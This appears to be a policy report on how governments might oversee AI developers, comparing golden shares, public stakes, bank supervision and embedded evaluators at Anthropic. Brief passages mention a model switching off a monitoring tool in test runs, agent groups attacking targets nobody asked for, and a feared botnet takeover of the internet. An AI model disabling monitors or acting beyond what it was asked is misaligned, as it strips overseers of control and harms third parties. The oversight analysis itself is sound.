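The best-documented use of the share came within three months. On 5 September 2025, US Steel said it would stop sending steel slabs to Granite City at the end of October, according to USW's *Not So Fast* (2025), a letter from the steelworkers' union. The company promised to keep paying the plant's nearly 800 workers, though they would have no regular production work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan and phoned the chief executive to tell him the president would invoke the share, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025). By 19 September, US Steel had dropped the plan.

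It isn't clear that the plan needed consent. US Steel had said it would keep the plant operational and lay nobody off, The Japan Times (2025) reported. This seems to be an argument that the plant would not be idle in the charter's sense, and the charter also allows temporary idling. No court had to decide, because the company gave way after a phone call. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to AM 920 The Answer's *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision*. In its letter, the union credits its own pressure. Both probably mattered, but there is no public written refusal from which to judge.

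In December U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City. Its *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* attributes the decision to customer demand. So the veto may have kept a useful plant running through a bad autumn, or the plant might have reopened without the veto.

The way Lutnick found out raises a worry about government vetoes over AI developers. He evidently learned of the plan after the workers did, and 800 steelworkers about to lose their work are hard to keep quiet. A few dozen engineers starting to use a new model internally would attract much less attention.

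### Golden shares in Britain, Europe and China

Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatised companies from hostile foreign takeovers, as Cooley and colleagues explain. The Atlantic Council gives the defence contractor BAE and the air traffic control provider NATS as examples. Typically the government kept one share with a veto over mergers and similar changes, according to ECGI (2026), a corporate governance institute. Such a share covers far fewer decisions than the golden share in US Steel. A veto suits takeovers well because they are rare, public and slow, and the government only has to say no. Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer also gives the government a say in the company's strategy.

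The European Court of Justice later ruled against several golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital without justification. In *Commission v France* (2002), the court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing its oil supply, but rejected its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse consent. On the same day, in *Commission v Belgium*, the court upheld Belgian golden shares in two gas and pipeline companies. The Belgian minister could object only to certain decisions, mainly about strategic assets such as pipelines, and had to act within strict time limits and give reasons that a court could review.

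American law has no equivalent of this test for golden shares. The US Steel share would probably have struggled to pass it, because its consent clause sets no deadlines and doesn't require the government to give reasons, and the list of decisions that need consent extends to the company's name. ECGI reports that golden shares are returning across Europe as governments worry about economic security, so the Belgian model may matter there again.

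Chinese state bodies hold small stakes in technology companies, sometimes as little as 1%, along with a board seat and influence over major decisions, according to Slatton's blog post *When the Government Gets Into Business*. The terms of individual stakes are hard to verify. TikTok, for example, suggests that the state's share in its parent company's business applies only to the Chinese subsidiary that runs its sister app Douyin, according to Techdirt. A 1% shareholder with one director can't outvote the others, so the influence presumably comes from the government's ability to punish the company in many other ways. An American administration can also use some of these ways, as ABC's licence dispute showed, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it brings.

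### Stakes without control

A public stake can be meant to spread AI's gains or to strengthen public oversight. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, considers the Sanders bill and OpenAI's proposal, and asks which forms of ownership serve each purpose. The American deals so far suggest that the two answers can be almost opposite. The government's share in US Steel pays nothing but lets it block many of the company's decisions, while its much more valuable stake in the chipmaker Intel lets it block almost none.

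In August 2025 the US government took 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, plus warrants to buy more later. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel was already due to receive and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the stake made the government Intel's largest single shareholder. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* explains that the agreement requires the government to vote for management's board nominees and proposals and against all others. The deal therefore strengthened Intel's executives against other shareholders rather than increasing oversight of them. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, although other chip stocks had also risen.

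OpenAI's proposal looks closer to the government's stake in Intel than to its golden share in US Steel. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reported in July that leading American AI companies would each put 5% of their equity into one government vehicle. The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. It was unclear whether rival developers supported the idea. A 5% holder would have no say over OpenAI's board unless the OpenAI Foundation agreed to share its sole right to appoint directors.

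The talks don't appear to have got far. A person familiar with them told Axios in July that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). No agreement is publicly known, and Wu was still describing a proposal on 5 November. Congress would probably have to act first. American Action Forum says Congress would need to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and write rules for investing, selling and spending the proceeds.

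| Arrangement | Money for the public | Formal control |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over listed decisions and one director |
| Intel stake | 9.9% of the shares, plus warrants | Almost none, as the government must vote with management |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of each company that joins | Undecided |
| Sanders bill (S. 4825) | 50% of each company covered | Votes and board seats |

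Some supporters see a benefit beyond money. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* argues that even a small public stake without votes could make AI companies more legitimate to people who no longer trust them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, similarly think that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public equity. But a stake without votes gives the public no way to act on its distrust. American Action Forum also fears that businesses would choose a government-backed developer's products to please the White House rather than because they were better, which could happen even if the government never voted its shares.

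### Owning a company and regulating it

The best-known objection to a public stake is that it would compromise the government as a regulator. As a part-owner, the government would gain when a model ships, because sales raise the company's value, so it would let through models it should have stopped.

How much an owner gains depends on the size of its stake. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or about $85 billion, a public fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small beside the federal budget. A fund with 50% would lose about $43 billion. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which is a bigger claim on a profitable developer's earnings than a 5% stake would be, and few people think this makes it unfit to regulate companies. But a stake is more visible than a tax, because its price would drop on the day the government blocked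 a release, and households that had come to expect a dividend would notice.

Owners also lose money from accidents. A fund with shares in every developer would have good reason to fear a disaster that turned the public against all of them, and little reason to care which one released its model first, so it might be more cautious about accidents than a single company's investors. But most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people and property outside the companies, so share prices would reflect only part of it.

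The government has already shown it is willing to hold up a release. In June 2026, days before reports of the 5% proposal appeared, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica argues that the timing shows why the state should not own part of what it may need to slow down. The timing also suggests another danger, that a company might hand over shares to get its models approved. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. A discussion in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised winning over the president and securing government contracts as possible motives. None of this proves that OpenAI was trying to trade shares for approval, but an official who controlled both the shares and the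 releases could demand that trade without putting it in writing.

The usual remedy is to have one body hold the shares and another regulate. FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) recommends a dedicated fund with professional managers, since the government now holds too many stakes to run them case by case. Canada's public pension fund shows how such a separation can work. According to the Hoover Institution, the fund's board, rather than elected politicians, appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and changing the governing law takes broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, is a more cautionary example. Despite its excellent reputation, parliament still argues about which companies the fund should exclude and how the fund should use its ownership rights.

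Copying Canada would be difficult because Congress could change an American fund's rules with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and because one president oversees both the Treasury and the agencies that would judge AI models. The US Steel share doesn't attempt a separation. Kimmitt, who exercises the veto, also runs the agency that investigates unfairly cheap steel imports, which compete with US Steel.

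Kimmitt's share pays no dividend, so he has no government investment income to protect. A pure veto removes the financial conflict of interest better than a separate fund does, and much better than non-voting shares, which give up control but keep the financial interest. It doesn't remove the political conflict, because an administration can want to save 800 jobs in Granite City, Illinois, without receiving a dividend. One that wants an AI developer to beat China might approve a model with little scrutiny for similar reasons. With a 5% stake, the political conflict is probably larger than the financial one.

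### The case for a narrow list

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that history settles the case against any government stake in an AI company. It calls such stakes golden shares, but its three main cases are ordinary state shareholdings. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom, saying that government backing let the company lobby to protect its old copper network instead of building a better one. At Airbus, the A380 airliner ran more than two years late, and the French president and German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal, supported by Renault's board, to keep one vote per share.

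R Street's German example is the weakest, because it compares Germany with Scandinavia, where Norway and Sweden also kept large stakes in their former telephone monopolies, Telenor and Telia. R Street concedes that Airbus became one of the world's two big makers of airliners. Renault is a more troubling case, because it shows that a government can change the terms of its own stake by changing the law. The French state had passed a law that gave long-term shareholders like itself double votes, and then bought enough shares to make sure the law applied to Renault.

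David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objects on political grounds. In response to the Sanders plan, he wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). R Street adds that AI companies produce text and advice that people use to form their beliefs, so political influence over them would do more damage than influence over a carmaker. The administration controlling the government's stakes will also change. Mueller (2026) reports that progressives, looking ahead to 2028, are already considering how to use those stakes for their own goals (*Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

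A veto confined to a short, published list would answer part of this. For an AI developer, the list might cover a sale to a foreign buyer, a transfer of model weights abroad and a cut in promised security spending. It would exclude a model's output on political topics. The Belgian conditions would suit such a veto well: a deadline after which the company may proceed, written reasons and court review. The holder would own no other shares, so it would have no dividends to protect or votes to trade. Almost nothing in R Street's history counts against this arrangement, because the governments it describes acted through large shareholdings and open-ended influence.

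Sacks's objection is harder to answer. US Steel's list is largely public, and it still grew to include the company's name and prices. The best-known use of the golden share was a phone call, which left no written reasons to publish and no refusal to challenge in court. A law could void any objection that the holder doesn't publish in writing, and could make companies disclose informal threats. But executives who depend on the government for contracts, chip licences or release approvals might still keep quiet.

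A short list would also leave out most of the decisions that worry safety researchers. Adding large training runs, internal use and releases to the list would cover those decisions, but officials would then need the staff and information to judge them every few weeks. The veto would bind only companies that had issued the share, so a developer could avoid it by refusing to issue one.

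## How bank supervisors constrain a bank without sitting on its board

Bank supervisors have no vote on the board, but unlike the holder of a golden share, they can order changes and have staff who read the bank's records all year. A bank can't avoid supervision by refusing to sign an agreement, because the law covers every bank that takes insured deposits. Supervisors succeeded slowly at Wells Fargo and failed at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in March 2023.

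### From a question to a closure

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises some state banks and the holding companies that own most large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises other state banks.

Supervisors assign each large bank its own team of examiners. Much of the team's work is what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring, which means meeting managers regularly and reading the bank's internal risk reports. Examiners also study particular subjects in depth. In a horizontal examination, supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. A regulator could use this method to learn that two AI developers had found the same dangerous fault, without putting anyone on both boards.

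Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. This access creates a security risk. In July 2026 the regulators said they would send and store less of banks' most sensitive information, partly by reading it on site, and would tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromised its data (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). An AI developer would have the same worry about giving regulators access to its model weights.

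Examiners then score the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and add an overall score that isn't an average of the others, according to GAO. These scores are called CAMELS ratings, after the initials of the six categories. They are secret because news of a bad rating could start a run. In 2022 Federal Reserve officials planned to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive was a director of the regional Federal Reserve Bank that supervised it. They considered removing him from the Reserve Bank's board but decided that this might reveal confidential information, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

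When examiners find a problem, they can escalate in steps:

- A finding tells the bank privately to fix something by a deadline. The formal names are "matter requiring attention" and, for urgent problems, "matter requiring immediate attention".
- A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement with the bank's board. It is usually private, and a court won't enforce it.
- A cease-and-desist order is binding and usually public. It can require specific repairs, and in an emergency the agency can issue a temporary order before any hearing. The statute, quoted in the Federal Register, also allows fines, for instance up to $25,000 a day for some reckless conduct, before adjustments for inflation.
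- A limit on growth or dividends can be part of an order. Some limits apply automatically when a bank's capital falls too low.
- A removal or prohibition order forces out a director or manager, or bans someone from banking. In one week of March 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced bans on former staff of two banks.
- Closure ends the business. The authority that chartered the bank shuts it, and the FDIC takes over what is left. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

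Banks fund much of their own supervision, but they don't pay the examiners. The OCC charges fees to the banks it supervises, the FDIC collects insurance premiums, and the Federal Reserve is funded mainly by income from its own securities. Each agency sets its examiners' salaries and only it can dismiss them, so a bank that dislikes a finding can appeal it but can't cut the examiner's pay.

Pressure can still reach examiners in other ways. The president can remove the head of the OCC, and a national bank can switch to a state charter and stop paying fees to the OCC. Career prospects can also influence examiners. A senior examiner must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, but other moves between regulators and banks are common. In 2018 Wells Fargo's chair was a former Federal Reserve governor, and the bank had just hired a former New York Fed official to manage its relations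 with regulators (Lincoln Daily News' *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo when bank needs to step on gas*).

### Why supervisors stay off the board

Supervisors assess a bank's directors and managers but "do not manage or run the banks", according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank. A supervisor who had voted for a strategy would later have to examine and rate it, and perhaps punish the bank for it. The bank could answer any criticism of the strategy by pointing out that the regulator had agreed to it. India's central bank wanted its nominees off bank boards because of this conflict between directing a bank and supervising it.

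Supervisors sometimes find fault with a bank's board itself. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* records that in May 2022 examiners told Silicon Valley Bank that its directors' oversight of risk management was inadequate. An official with a seat on that board would have been among the directors at fault.

Supervisors can know more about a bank's problems than its directors do, even without a seat on the board. At Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve found that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems, meaning its difficulty in raising cash quickly, until November 2022, a year after examiners had issued six findings on liquidity. A government director who relied on those updates would have known less than the examiners did.

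### Wells Fargo's growth cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees, trying to meet sales targets, had opened accounts in customers' names without their permission. The number of possible fake accounts later rose to 3.5 million. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) adds that every director had to sign the order and received a letter confirming that the board had not met supervisors' expectations.

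Wells Fargo also agreed that year to replace four of its 16 directors, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Fed: Wells Fargo to replace four board members* (2018). The order may not have caused all four departures, because the bank had already said it expected three directors to retire before its April shareholder meeting. Still, the Federal Reserve publicly criticised the board and saw a quarter of its members leave, without taking a seat itself.

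The cap on Wells Fargo's growth gave the bank a continuing reason to finish the repairs. The bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in the first year, less than 2% of what it had earned in 2017, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. It could have paid a fine of that size once and moved on, but the cap stayed in place until the work was done. The Federal Reserve didn't have to design the repairs; its staff checked them after outside reviewers had.

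The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) announced the end of the cap on 3 June 2025. The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after what the Federal Reserve (2026) called nearly a decade of work. By then the bank had about $2.1 trillion in assets, only about 8% more than at the end of 2017 (Wells Fargo, 2026).

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited Wells Fargo's progress to focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision, and said all three would need to continue (regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025)). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee were more critical. In a June 2025 letter, they listed penalties the bank had incurred since the order, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. The cap evidently got the bank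 to rebuild its controls, but it did not end misconduct.

A similar order could freeze an AI developer's computing power while it fixed its security, but let it keep selling its existing products. This would be less effective than the asset cap on Wells Fargo, because a bank can't grow without more assets, whereas a developer can make more capable models with the same computing power by finding better methods, as OpenAI did with o1-mini. A freeze that lasted seven years, as the Wells Fargo cap did, would also span several generations of models.

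### The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies and their investors deposited money. Most of these deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

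Examiners knew the bank was badly run. It had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and twelve of them required immediate attention. One of these, on fixing weaknesses in the bank's computer systems, had been open since June 2020.

The supervisors were much slower to escalate. They rated the bank's management satisfactory until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect a memorandum about its technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. GAO (2023) also found that regulators had not escalated in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a warning has little force if the company knows an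 order will never follow.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed with the Federal Reserve's diagnosis, arguing that supervisors were assertive enough but focused on the bank's processes instead of the risks that destroyed it. The supervisors' findings give this argument some support. About 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Only one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk, which had caused the losses on securities. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled that risk as early as 2020 but had reported them only as advice.

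Better priorities would therefore have helped but would not have been enough. The six liquidity findings addressed the right subject, yet they had been open for 16 months when the bank ran out of cash.

### What the Swiss regulator could not do

Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, escalated much further at Credit Suisse, but the bank still failed. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA demanded extra capital and restricted some of the bank's business. In 2021, two of Credit Suisse's clients, Greensill and Archegos, collapsed, and FINMA wrote to the bank's chairman that it doubted management could handle difficult situations. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 executive board members were new.

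None of this restored confidence. After years of scandals and losses, clients withdrew their money from Credit Suisse so fast in March 2023 that the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS. The bank had met the capital and liquidity requirements, as FINMA (2023) acknowledges.

FINMA says it reached the limits of its legal powers. It could not impose fines and could publicise its enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances. It could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it showed that the strategy created risks the bank had not sufficiently limited, for instance by holding enough capital against them.

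FINMA had even less control over pay. Over ten years Credit Suisse lost 2.1 billion Swiss francs and awarded more than 33 billion in bonuses and other variable pay. Under pressure from FINMA, the bank cut the 2022 total from a planned 1.75 billion francs to 1 billion, but FINMA never tried to force a deeper cut because it expected to lose in court.

Others think FINMA could have done more with the powers it had. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it used many of them but never the strongest. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed mismanagement for the collapse but concluded that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger. FINMA also used its own report to request new powers, so it had a reason to stress the ones it lacked. Fining the bank might have made things worse, since the report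 lists fines among the costs that reduced the bank's capital.

FINMA's complaint about individual responsibility is more convincing. To act against a manager, it had to prove that the manager's own conduct had caused a serious breach, which is hard in a bank where responsibilities overlap. It opened proceedings against eight managers. Three cases ended without a ruling when the managers promised never to hold such a post again, and five were still pending in December 2023.

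### Making named managers responsible

FINMA wants Switzerland to adopt a senior managers regime, which Britain introduced in March 2016 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority must both approve a person before they can take a top job at a British bank. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the manager, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

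One case involved a decision close to the kind an AI developer makes. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the system's supplier.

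An AI law could give similar statements to the head of security and the person who approves releases, so they would know in advance what they had to answer for. The regulator would influence who ran the company without choosing any directors, and it would be clearer who was to blame than after a committee vote. But the power to approve executives is also a power to veto them, and an administration could use it to reject a candidate for their politics while citing fitness. The law would therefore have to require reasons that a court could review.

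Britain is now lightening the regime. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve its burden on companies, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer jobs. It also wanted to remove from statute a related scheme, under which banks certify less senior staff themselves, so that the regulators could simplify the scheme.

### The American rules of 2026

An OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 redefined unsafe banking and narrowed what American examiners may criticise. Unless a bank has broken a banking law, a finding now has to meet the rule's test of material financial harm. Examiners may still mention lesser weaknesses in a "supervisory observation", but the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that managers don't have to present these to the board and can decide whether to act on them.

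The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC rule on "unsafe or unsound practices" but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). Regulators have also proposed changes to the CAMELS ratings (Campbell, *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*, 2026). Nearly 200 more banks may now wait 18 months between on-site examinations instead of 12 (Law360, *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*).

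Supporters of the rule told the regulators that many findings had little to do with financial risk and that bank employees spent more and more time carrying out examiners' instructions. They also objected that examiners were in effect making rules privately, bank by bank, when regulators are supposed to make them in public. A bank can cite a published standard in an appeal. Silicon Valley Bank's list supports their argument, because a board with 31 problems to fix can easily lose sight of the few that could destroy the bank. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, says the aim is to focus supervision, not to weaken it (Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*).

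Opponents of the new rule argued that sloppy procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble. The regulators replied in the Federal Register that nobody had demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience. That reply is surprisingly confident, given that the Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that the need to accumulate evidence had delayed its supervisors. The new rule could cause similar delays, since examiners now usually have to show a reasonable prospect of financial harm before they can require a bank to fix a problem. On the other hand, examiners may escalate faster with fewer findings to follow up, and after one month there is no evidence for either effect.

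*Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the change as making banks more responsible for managing their own risks. Banks have some reason to do this well because their shareholders lose money first, but an AI developer has less because outsiders would bear most of the harm. An examiner at an AI developer would also find mainly procedural faults, such as a skipped test or too many employees with access to model weights. These seldom cost the company anything until there is an accident, so a copy of the American rule would downgrade most of them to observations.

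### What banking has that AI lacks

Banks and supervisors agree on how to measure a bank's protection against losses. A capital ratio divides the bank's capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%, and it could lose $8 billion before its depositors and other creditors lost anything. Because the ratio is a number, the law can set automatic consequences for when it falls too low, such as a limit on dividends. The ratio is imperfect, since Credit Suisse met its requirements and still failed, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI developer. Computing power is easy to count but is a poor guide to danger, and a score on a safety test depends on who chose the test.

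Supervisors also know the usual causes of bank failures from well over a century of cases. They had a rough idea of how fast a run could go, too. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank later lost twice as much in one day, so even a long record can be a poor guide when technology changes. The record for AI is a handful of incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. An AI supervisor who saw a model switch off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 runs could order the company to explain it, but could not use past disasters to judge whether such results usually matter.

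Banks accept close supervision by government examiners in return for deposit insurance. The government promises to repay depositors, so they leave their money in the bank without checking its accounts, and the bank gets cheap funding. The government also has a financial reason to examine the bank, since its fund pays if the bank fails, and it can threaten to withdraw the insurance.

Supervision once worked without that promise. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house. It inspected members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel any that failed, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. But members needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another, and AI developers receive no comparable benefit that a supervisor could take away. Congress could create one, for example by limiting the liability of companies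 that accept supervision, although this would also give those companies less reason to be careful.

The FDIC can usually close a bank on a Friday and have another bank serving its customers on Monday. A supervisor who shut down an AI developer would have to protect its model weights from theft, decide whether to switch off agents already running, and find someone to maintain systems that hospitals or banks might depend on. Until somebody plans for this, a threat to close a leading developer will be hard to believe, which also weakens every milder order backed by that threat.

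Trained examiners may be the scarcest resource. The team supervising Silicon Valley Bank grew from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, and FINMA used about 40 full-time posts to supervise Credit Suisse and UBS together. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the assets of American banks grew by 37%. Assigning 20 examiners to each of the five to ten frontier AI companies would take 100 to 200 people. That is a small agency by federal standards, but it would have to outbid the developers for most of the few people who can assess a frontier model. Developers that have promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices, an arrangement partly modeled on bank supervision, will be hiring from the same group.

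## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites bank supervision as a precedent, but the evaluators it proposes, unlike bank supervisors, could not give orders. Whether they are enough depends largely on what they may publish and whether anyone acts on it.

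### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

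His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for its competitors. The other two steps depend on the first, because no company will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals have.

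Other AI leaders mostly welcomed the plan. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked the direction but thought the details needed work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang preferred good engineering to slowing down, but he also wanted independent evaluators, much like financial auditors. If people on both sides of the argument about slowing down accept evaluators, they probably don't expect them to interfere much.

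On 29 September the White House turned the idea into a joint promise, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The Accord sets out four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a similar committee, the safety committee of its Foundation.

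None of the four layers is a public official. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* that the Accord has no penalties and creates no legally binding rules. A company that dropped a layer would therefore break its promise without breaking the law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

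### The evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. The evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. The conversations may matter most, since an engineer might confide in an evaluator at the next desk more readily than in a government director.

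Accenture is an awkward choice, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its sales. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but its heavy use of Claude Code will make it harder to claim operational independence.

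METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has a better claim to independence. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most of METR's funding comes from donations. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. It has taken no money from AI companies, so Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

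Evaluators can also depend on AI companies socially. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Evaluators also face political attacks. The Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have criticised some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. An administration that shared this suspicion could easily ignore their warnings.

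Gyges thinks METR has too few people as well. It has six staff at Anthropic, while about 20 examiners were supervising Silicon Valley Bank by the end of 2021, and that team was still too slow. Hiring more people would help with the workload but perhaps not with the friendships, since most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked alongside the people who build them.

### What METR could publish

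Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access.

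Two reviews dated 5 November were harder tests of the arrangement. In one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it described the important gaps.

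The other was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how little Anthropic's public account differed from what it told METR. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording left out Anthropic's doubt, though it wasn't false. Nobody could have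 noticed the omission without reading both versions, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators into AI companies even if all they can do is write about what they find.

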